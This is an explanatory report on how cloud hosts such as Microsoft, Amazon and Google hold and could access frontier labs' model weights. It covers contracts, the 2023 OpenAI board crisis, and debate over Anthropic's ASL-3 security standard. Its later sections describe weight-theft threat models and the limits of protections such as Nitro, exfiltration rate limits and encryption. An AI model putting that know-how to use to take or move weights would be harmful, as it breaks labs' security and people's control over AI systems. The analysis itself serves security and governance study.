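# Physical custody of frontier model weights by cloud and data-center hosts

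## What a data-center host holds when it runs a lab's model

Physical custody of model weights means control of the machines that store or run an AI model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are most of what a company gets for the money it spends on that training. Some of the labs that build the most capable models, such as Google and Meta, own very large numbers of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. These companies are hosts, meaning they own or operate the data centers or clouds on which labs train their models or answer their users. Some hosts also invest in the labs, buy from them and compete with them, so it matters what a host can do with a lab's model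 when it controls the machines.

### Weights, training and serving

A language model is in effect a very long formula, and its weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in it. A trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. A consumer portable drive can hold that much, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can move a terabyte in under fifteen minutes.

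To run the model, chips have to hold all of it in their fast memory. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them. Anyone with a readable copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. A host already has the chips, which a thief who steals the file will often lack.

Training produces the weights, which start as random numbers. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this process for weeks or months, and later stages train the model on scored tasks. Thousands of chips must exchange results throughout, so a lab does its largest training runs in a few tightly connected clusters.

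Serving a model, also called inference, does not change its weights. The chips use them to compute an answer to each request. Copies of the model do not need to communicate with each other, so a lab can spread them across many data centers. OpenAI serves about one billion people this way. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving and the other half to research and training.

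Serving a model puts finished weights in many buildings, but the lab can usually do without any one building. Training exposes fewer copies but ties the lab to particular sites, and losing a site in the middle of a run causes a delay that is hard to make up.

Besides weights, a training cluster holds the code that defines the model and the training method, the training data, logs of past runs, and checkpoints, which are snapshots of a partly trained model that let engineers resume after a crash. A checkpoint can be several times larger than the finished model because it normally includes extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what governments could ask of hosts, lists algorithms and training data alongside weights as things that hosts should help protect from theft. The logs probably belong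 on that list too, because they record the results of experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. A rival with the finished weights could run today's model, but to build the next one it would want the code and the record of failed experiments.

### From managed services to leased buildings

A host does the most work in a managed model service, where a cloud company runs a lab's model on its own machines and sells access to its own customers. Anthropic offers its Claude models through three of these services, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI set out to do the same in October 2026 by adding Google to the cloud companies that offer its models, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

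A lab that sells access to its model through a host's cloud service gives up some control over the machines. Epoch AI notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that a lab may lack operational control over this capacity, and so cannot switch it from serving customers to research. Epoch AI estimates that these services accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025, and that the capacity Microsoft used to serve OpenAI models was at most about a quarter the size of the fleet OpenAI itself directed.

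A lab that rents cloud machines runs its own software on them. The host supplies the building, power, chips and network, replaces broken parts and bills the lab. Heim and colleagues find that hosts already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. These are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much computing power it uses. To tell what data the customer trains on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, the host would need direct access to the customer's code and data.

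This describes what a host learns in ordinary business. A host that spied on its customer would be in a much stronger position because it controls the hardware. Its main obstacle would be encryption that protects data even while the chips are processing it.

A dedicated cluster is the same arrangement with a single tenant. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity at several US sites, which no other customers will share. The first part should open in the first half of 2027. Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, is an older and larger case. Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips there by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user. Exclusive use removes the risk that another customer on the same machines could access the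 weights, but it does little to reduce the risk from the host, whose technicians still have to open the racks.

Hosts do the least when the lab leases a building and fills it with chips it has chosen. Anthropic started doing this in 2026 under the name Anthropic Direct. It leases chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities that contractors operate for it, and the first such site opened during the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Judging by the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic mostly rents these chips rather than buying them. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

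Even here, other companies own or control the buildings and hardware the lab uses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement for a group of sites that will house Google-designed chips, known as TPUs. At Lake Mariner, subsidiaries of the developer TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, a data-center operator, rents them and supplies space and operating services to Anthropic. A separate company, set up for the purpose with borrowed money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which guarantees most of that debt, can take over the lease on the racks or have them sold. If Fluidstack stops paying its rent, Google can take over the lease on the building. In normal operation, the people nearest the weights work for Fluidstack, but at least four other firms have some claim on the racks or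 the buildings.

OpenAI will likewise be a tenant, with a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

### Four powers of a host

Claims that cloud companies "control" AI labs tend to conflate four things. Physical custody is possession of the machines. Readable access is the practical ability to get the weights in unencrypted form and copy them. A licence is a contractual right to use the weights. Cut-off is the suspension or ending of the lab's access to the machines, and a host that can impose it can stop the lab's work.

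In a hypothetical case, a lab serves one model from a data center in Ohio and does business with a hosting company called Northgate.

Suppose first that Northgate only stores an encrypted backup of the weights in Oregon, and the lab keeps the key. Northgate then has only custody of a copy. It cannot read the file and has no right to use it, and the lab's users in Ohio would not notice if Northgate shut down the storage.

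Now suppose that Northgate stores nothing, but the lab asks Northgate's engineers to find a fault in the Ohio system and gives them a login to read files for a week. The engineers can copy the weights from machines that Northgate neither owns nor runs. Their contract forbids them to use the model, and they can't shut anything down with that login.

Northgate might instead invest in the lab and receive the right to build the model into its own products. It could sue to enforce that right, but it couldn't run the model until the lab handed over a copy.

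In a final case, Northgate owns the Ohio building and supplies its electricity, while the lab's own staff run the machines behind a locked door. Northgate can shut down the service immediately by cutting the power, but it cannot read the weights and is not permitted to use them. It also does not control the machines unless it forces its way into the locked room.

Hosts usually hold several of these powers at once. A company with custody of the machines a lab uses can nearly always switch them off, whatever it has promised, and is well placed to read what is on them unless encryption prevents it. Licences don't depend on custody. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology stopped being exclusive in 2026, but Microsoft would keep it on paper even if OpenAI moved all its machines elsewhere.

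A host can cut a lab off by ending its contract as well as physically. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either party can end SpaceX's agreements to supply Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Physical cut-off is faster, but most hosts have good commercial reasons never to use it, particularly where the lab must pay a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Heim and colleagues want governments to use this power for public purposes. Hosts would restrict computing power for developers that break AI rules, and could in some cases disable a model that behaved dangerously. The proposal assumes that hosts can do these things.

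### Which labs run on whose machines

Anthropic's prospectus makes its hosting arrangements unusually clear. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it added SpaceX in May 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI publishes no such document, but Epoch AI lists its principal hosts in 2026 as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a rough tally that counts every contract at face value, also lists Amazon as a supplier to both labs, under contracts worth $248 billion in total. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was also running ChatGPT on Google's cloud, according to a CNBC report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商*.

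| Lab | Owns most of its machines? | Where it runs, December 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave; leased sites with Fluidstack | Epoch AI; Forlini; Global Data Center Hub |
| OpenAI | No | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google; TensorWave due from 2027, SB Energy from 2028 | Epoch AI; AIStockWire; 凤凰网; Dina; Deutscher |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Yes, through its parent | Google; Google also has a contract for 110,000 SpaceX chips from October 2026 | Epoch AI |
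| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | Yes, through its parent | Meta; also contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius | Epoch AI |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | Yes, through its parent | SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis; probably some Oracle cloud | Epoch AI |

The list of hosts is surely incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that the prospectus never names Akamai, though Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to that company.

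An AI developer that owns its machines may still rent chips to or from competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has contracted to rent chips from SpaceX. SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, while its own AI division competes with Google and Anthropic. A lab inside a large company also has to share chips with the rest of the company and its customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind had the use of a little under half of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, with much of the rest going to cloud customers and Google's other products.

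### Why custody would matter more if one lab pulled ahead

While several labs have models of similar quality, a host that misused one lab's weights would gain little that it could not buy, and a lab that lost a host would mostly lose money and some months. If one lab pulled far ahead and its models extended the lead by speeding up research on their successors, a copy of its weights would be worth more than any model on the market, and an interruption of a few weeks could decide whether the lead lasted. Whoever runs the machines could then partly control that lead. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that would mean a small set of companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A host among them would have the chips to run a copied model at scale, and a lab it had cut off would have few other places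 to go. Anthropic already warns investors of a milder version of this risk. It wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, and that they could use what they learn about its business as suppliers to compete with it. To depend less on any one of them, Anthropic spent years building software that spreads its work across four families of chips and several clouds.

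## Microsoft and OpenAI: a host licensed to use the weights

Microsoft has run OpenAI's models in its data centers for years. Unlike most hosts, it also has a licence to use the models it hosts in its own products, which lasts until 2032. The contract is confidential, but the two companies have published summaries of its main revisions. More details became public in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers presented internal messages and sworn testimony to a jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

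### From donated computing to an exclusive licence

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and did its early research on Amazon's cloud. In 2016 it switched to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, after Sam Altman, now its chief executive, negotiated $50 million of donated computing, according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed. OpenAI's computing needs were still small enough that it could change hosts easily. A year later Microsoft decided that 10,000 servers for an OpenAI video-game project would cost it too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in an internal email that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

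The relationship changed in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in exchange for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. Scott had looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google at training models and "got very, very worried". Microsoft also obtained a veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of corporate structure. The partnership agreement required approval for these from investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85% of it. The nonprofit's board kept the power to hire and fire the chief executive.

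Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that over the three deals Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to commercialise its technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the courtroom that Microsoft also won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. This right could be worth as much as the licence to a host that wants to do more than run finished models, because engineers who sit with the lab's staff can learn how the lab trains its models.

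The early contracts gave Microsoft no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing all later ones, according to Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

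### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its executives heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Nadella testified that he never got a clear reason for the firing, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

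Microsoft's most drastic possible response was to switch off the Azure machines on which OpenAI then trained and ran all its models. Two days into the crisis, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power and withhold its next instalment of cash. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion and had reportedly delivered only a fraction. OpenAI might have sued, but Kahn thought Microsoft could do serious damage before the case reached court. OpenAI could not have moved quickly to another cloud, because chips were scarce and it had tens of millions of paying customers.

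Microsoft's licence also left it better placed than an ordinary host to withstand the effects of cutting off OpenAI. A host that only has custody of a lab's weights loses the lab's product if it shuts the lab out. Microsoft could in principle have shut down ChatGPT and kept running the same models in Copilot, its own AI assistant, and for its Azure customers. Its legal right to do so would have been less clear. If Microsoft had broken its hosting contract, OpenAI could have argued that the licence ended too, and neither company has published the clauses that would settle the question.

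There is no sign that Microsoft made the threat. On the day of the firing, Nadella publicly promised to stay committed to the partnership, and he did so again two days later in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). GeekWire's account of the crisis, which draws on more than 200 court documents, mentions no threat to OpenAI's computing. Musk's side chose those exhibits and had good reason to include any evidence of one. Still, the board knew that Microsoft owned the machines OpenAI used, so Microsoft may not have needed to mention it.

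Microsoft instead used an offer of jobs. By Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the shares they had yet to receive. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new research team. Hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would follow. The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him.

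Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us". She said it made the employees' threat to leave far more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported her account alongside Nadella's explanation that he wanted to keep the staff from starting a separate company or going to other recruiters. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had also voted for the firing, said he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

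Several senior people resigned on the Friday night, before any offer existed, and employees stood to lose money if the board's decision scared off investors who were about to buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so Microsoft can't be said to have caused the revolt. But it gave the staff somewhere to go together, which other employers would have struggled to match. Google could have paid the salaries, but at Microsoft the researchers would probably have kept the clusters they were already using and, through the licence, much of their own earlier work. Custody and the licence therefore mattered even though Microsoft never openly used either against OpenAI.

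Microsoft then helped choose the new board. In text messages with Altman, Nadella rejected one candidate and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, but Summers joined the board.

### Whether Microsoft could have continued without OpenAI

Around that time Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft would be fine if OpenAI vanished. The quotation circulates in several versions, and Windows Central ran the boldest in its headline, *Microsoft CEO says "It wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow."* According to The American Bazaar, Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella at trial with the words "We have all the IP rights and all the capability" and the remark that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been trying to reassure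 customers that they could count on Microsoft.

The claim was probably true for services that customers were already using. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure and had built them into Copilot, so it already had working copies, the machines to run them and a licence. OpenAI's collapse would not have immediately stopped these services. The AGI gap in the contract also posed little danger. The board would have had to declare that OpenAI had already reached AGI, which few people would have believed of GPT-4, and even then Microsoft would have kept its existing models.

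The claim looks much weaker for the models that would have come next. The best evidence is that Microsoft considered spending $25 billion on OpenAI's staff that weekend, though it already had the weights and some of the know-how. It would have had little need to do so if it had all the capability. Part of that sum would have gone toward keeping the staff from competitors, since Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome was for them to "go to our competition". But he also told the court that a mass departure would have been very bad for both Microsoft and OpenAI, and that Microsoft had taken a risk by leaving its AI development to a startup. Microsoft has since begun training its own large models, which is a better test of whether a host can carry on a lab's research.

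### The October 2025 agreement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would drop the structure that limited its investors' profits. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to do so. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft's veto from 2019 covered a conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also said that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights" at OpenAI. Because of the veto, Microsoft did not need voting rights in this negotiation.

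*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises the resulting agreement of October 28, 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company after the agreement, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply any new computing OpenAI needed. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

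The agreement treats "models and products" as one of two parts of OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft's rights to them run through 2032 and now include models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. A lawyer for Musk dated these post-AGI rights to the 2023 deal, but OpenAI's statement that the rights "now" include such models and Piedmont Exedra's report of the testimony both fit 2025 better.

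The other part is "research IP", which the companies define as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. It includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to research IP end after 2030, or sooner if the panel verifies AGI.

OpenAI wrote that research IP "does not include" model architecture, model weights, the code that runs a model, the code that adapts it to new tasks, or anything related to data-center hardware and software. Microsoft loses its rights to research IP early, so this exclusion lets it keep its rights to the weights for longer. OpenAI confirmed in the same sentence that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". Some press coverage left this unclear. Ticong's summary, for example, gives the 2030 limit on research rights but doesn't mention the weights, so a reader might suppose that Microsoft loses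 those in 2030 too.

Microsoft therefore kept the rights it needs to run and adapt finished OpenAI models, but by the end of 2030 it would lose its rights to OpenAI's methods for developing new ones. Until then, it may use OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, which the earlier contract had barred. If it does so before OpenAI declares AGI, it must keep its models under a limit on computing power, which the companies set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

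It is less clear whether the weights of an unreleased model count as research IP. Suppose OpenAI trains a very capable model and gives it only to its own researchers. Research IP includes models for internal use but excludes model weights. OpenAI introduced the list of exclusions with the words "Beyond that", which suggests that internal models are research IP, including their weights, and that the exclusions apply to everything else. On that reading, Microsoft could claim such a model until 2030 but not in 2031. If the exclusions also cover internal models, it could claim the weights through 2032. The difference hardly matters before 2030 unless the panel verifies AGI, which is when an unreleased model would be most valuable.

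### Amazon's investment and the end of exclusivity

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could run some products on any cloud, but only Azure could host its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. This restriction also covered API products that OpenAI developed with another company. The only stated exception was for US national security customers.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 put pressure on this rule, because Amazon presumably did not want its own cloud customers' requests to be processed on a competitor's machines. On February 27, the day OpenAI announced the new funding, it published a joint statement with Microsoft that nothing in their contract had changed (OpenAI, 2026). Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which process each request without data from earlier ones. If a joint product with Amazon made stateless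 calls to an OpenAI model, Azure would host them. Microsoft would also receive a share of the revenue from OpenAI's deals with other clouds.

AI agents that keep a memory over a long task are not "stateless", so the companies had left room for Amazon to host them. But the boundary would have been hard to enforce, because a service that remembers a user's task can still work by sending a series of separate requests to a model. Microsoft and OpenAI presented themselves as in agreement and said their contract had always contemplated partnerships like the one with Amazon, but they dropped the restriction two months later.

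OpenAI (2026) announced the amendment on April 27 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI may now serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and new products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could license the same technology to others.

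In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue when it resells OpenAI's products on its cloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). Under the October agreement, those payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI, but now they continue regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves.

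| | Agreements of 2019–2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud supplier | API products on Azure, with an exception for US national security; other products on any cloud | Any cloud; products normally come to Azure first |
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, with no rights after AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
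| Research methods and internal models | "Know-how"; treatment of internal models not public | Through 2030 or until verified AGI, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Cloud fees and a share of profits | Another $250 billion of Azure purchases; a revenue share until verified AGI | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Sources | Piedmont Exedra; GeekWire | OpenAI | OpenAI; Axios |

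### What the published terms leave open

In its April announcement, which is much shorter than the October one, OpenAI did not mention research IP, internal models or the expert panel. The companies called the April agreement an amendment, so the October terms they did not address probably still apply. If so, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models through 2030, and a finding of AGI by the panel would still end those rights early. But the companies also wanted to "simplify" the partnership, and they may have dropped these provisions without announcing it.

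Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), published three months later, describes the company's rights as covering OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure", for use in Microsoft's products. "Infrastructure" probably refers to the data-center designs and software on the October list. The report doesn't make clear whether "models" includes those that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers.

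Whether the October terms still apply could become the most important question in the contract if OpenAI pulled far ahead with an unreleased model. Microsoft would have a legal claim to that model if they do. If the terms lapsed in April, OpenAI could keep the model from Microsoft by not releasing it, which would give OpenAI a reason to hold back its strongest systems, or at least to release them late.

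Microsoft would also need a copy of the weights. The companies have never published a delivery schedule, so outsiders don't know whether Microsoft receives weights as soon as training ends, when a product launches or only when it asks. The delay might be trivial for a model that already runs on Azure in a form Microsoft can read. But as OpenAI moves more of its training to other hosts, Microsoft has to rely more on the licence and less on already having the weights.

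The companies have also not said whether Microsoft must delete the weights when its licence ends in 2032. Microsoft will presumably still have the files then, but no longer have the right to use them. This may not matter much, because old weights lose value quickly. It would matter more if Microsoft had trained later models on the output of OpenAI's models, because deleting the original files would not remove what the later models had learned.

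### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, predicted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's main return would come from Azure revenue, not from the investment itself. Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's sales. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion. In a recording played to jurors in the Musk trial, Wetter said Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total through the relationship. He must have given that figure before most of the recent growth, or counted more narrowly.

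Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from the previous quarter and about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising in the same three months. Microsoft had told investors in its annual report that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in any of the past three fiscal years. If OpenAI keeps buying at the latest rate, Microsoft will not be able to repeat that statement in next year's report.

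Microsoft's newer businesses are more exposed to OpenAI than the company as a whole. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The figure is rough because AI revenue has no standard definition. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, made in October 2025, also equals more than a third of the $678 billion of future revenue that Microsoft had under contract with business customers at the end of June 2026. To meet this demand, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun.

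All this makes a cut-off much less attractive to Microsoft than it might have looked in 2023. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, about as much as it had brought in during an average quarter of that year, and would struggle to pay if it lost its machines. Microsoft would also damage a company it owns 27% of and shares revenue with. OpenAI would lose less than in 2023 because it now has other hosts. But revenue overstates what Microsoft has at stake. Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on OpenAI's business, and it could rent many of the same machines to other customers while AI chips remain scarce.

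## Anthropic on Amazon and Google: running a model without rights to its weights

Amazon and Google run Anthropic's Claude models in their data centers and have invested heavily in the company, but neither seems to have anything like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. The news site The Information reported this difference in early 2024 in *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*. Two people familiar with Anthropic's agreement told the site that Amazon and Google did not get access to the weights. Another source said that Microsoft had the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could use them to recreate much of OpenAI's software.

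"Access" must have meant permission here. Amazon had been selling Claude through Bedrock, its managed model service, since 2023, so working copies of the model were already on its machines. Amazon needs Anthropic's consent to copy the model there and sell its answers. That consent amounts to a narrow licence, whose terms are not public. In *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of the two partnerships from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, Richard Werner describes Bedrock as a distribution channel and writes that Anthropic has given Amazon no intellectual property rights comparable to Microsoft's. Amazon and Google also use Claude themselves, as paying customers.

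The evidence is weaker than for Microsoft, because OpenAI has published a summary of its licence and Anthropic has not. The Information's sources were anonymous, and Anthropic has since signed much larger agreements with Amazon and Google. But Anthropic could hardly have left a competitor's right to build products from its main asset out of its prospectus, because investors would want to know about it. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no such right.

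If Anthropic collapsed or withdrew Claude from Bedrock, Amazon might still have the weights. But unlike Microsoft with OpenAI's models in 2023, it would probably have no legal basis for running them once its permission ended.

### Where the copies of Claude sit

According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, an outside supplier delivers its model and the software that runs it to Amazon, which copies both into a "model deployment account". Amazon keeps a separate account for each supplier in each region. Its Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the supplier cannot log in to them. When a customer sends a request, Amazon's machines run it through the weights and return an answer. The customer never receives the weights, and the supplier does not see the request or the answer.

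Amazon built the service this way for its customers, many of whom do not want an AI lab to read their data. As a side effect, a copy of Anthropic's model weights, its most valuable property, is stored in an account that Anthropic cannot access. Anthropic would have to ask Amazon for the logs to find out whether anyone had tried to copy the weights.

Neither company has published who holds the encryption keys for these copies. Anthropic could in principle keep the master key in its own Amazon account and let Bedrock use it. Anthropic could then stop Amazon from loading new copies, but this would not protect a copy that is already running, because ordinary chips can compute only with unencrypted weights. Encrypted storage mainly protects against someone who steals a drive. Only confidential computing, which encrypts or isolates data while the chips process it, could hide a running model from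 the company that operates the machine.

Amazon also restricts its own staff. Mantle, its newer software for running models on Bedrock, gives them no way to log in remotely and accepts only updates that Amazon has signed. These restrictions also protect the weights, but Amazon's public promise covers its customers' requests and the answers they receive. If Amazon has promised Anthropic anything about the weights, it did so in a private contract.

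Google gives less detail about Claude on its Vertex AI service, but it describes its general defence against insiders. A second employee has to review software that can reach users' data before it runs in Google's data centers, and Google's systems check that the review has happened.

Most of Anthropic's computing takes place outside these services, on machines it rents directly. Anthropic owns the cloud account for these machines, chooses the keys, and decides which of its employees can log in. On Amazon's cloud, the machines run on the Nitro System, custom chips and software that manage each server and give Amazon's operators no way to log in to a customer's machine. Amazon's service terms include this restriction.

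Nitro therefore gives Anthropic more assurance on rented machines than on Bedrock. Nitro protects the customer from Amazon's staff, and Anthropic is the customer when it rents a machine. On Bedrock the account belongs to another part of Amazon, so Anthropic also has to trust the Bedrock team.

### Whether a cloud company could take the weights

In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, publicly argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy because of its cloud hosts. The policy promised that models at its third safety level, ASL-3, would be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal their weights. Anthropic's list of these attackers included "corporate espionage teams."

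Habryka reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run machines that process Claude's weights. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team unlimited physical access to those machines, and a moderately skilled team could then read the weights. If so, Anthropic was not protected against the espionage teams of these three very capable competitors.

Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception. Habryka asked whether this covered theft backed by a host's executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 14, 2025 policy change had dealt with the concern. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covered, about a week before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

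The argument then shifted to who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic took this to include people at partner companies, so he considered Habryka's scenario outside the policy. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read it that way. He estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to the weights, and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders who did.

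Habryka was more persuasive about the wording. A reader who sees corporate espionage teams on the list would not guess that it excludes teams from the companies with the most direct access. Karnofsky's reading has some support, though, because the US government's cybersecurity agency also counts outsiders as insiders if an organisation has given them access. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights, while the policy referred to access to the machines, and he couldn't explain the difference. He said he would push for a clearer next version and that including so much specific detail in the policy had probably been a mistake.

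The meaning of the text was disputed, but Anthropic's staff had confirmed that the ASL-3 standard did not cover a host that decided, as a company, to take the weights.

Another reply to Habryka argued that a competent cloud company doesn't let employees read customers' data just because they can walk into the building, and gave Amazon's Nitro as the example. NCC Group, a security firm that Amazon had hired to review Nitro's design, found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about it. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He also pointed out that Anthropic had itself described what data centers would need to withstand physical attacks, which suggested to him that current ones did not have it.

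They were largely discussing different attackers. Nitro is a good defence against a single technician or administrator who wants to steal something. But Amazon designs Nitro's chips, writes its software and signs its updates, so the company could in principle change the system to make the weights readable.

Anthropic's own defences have the same weakness. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives a security team time to notice. But a host supplies the network equipment and could carry a copy out on a drive. The host's own staff are probably a stronger protection, because a theft ordered by the host would need help from engineers in several teams, any of whom could report it.

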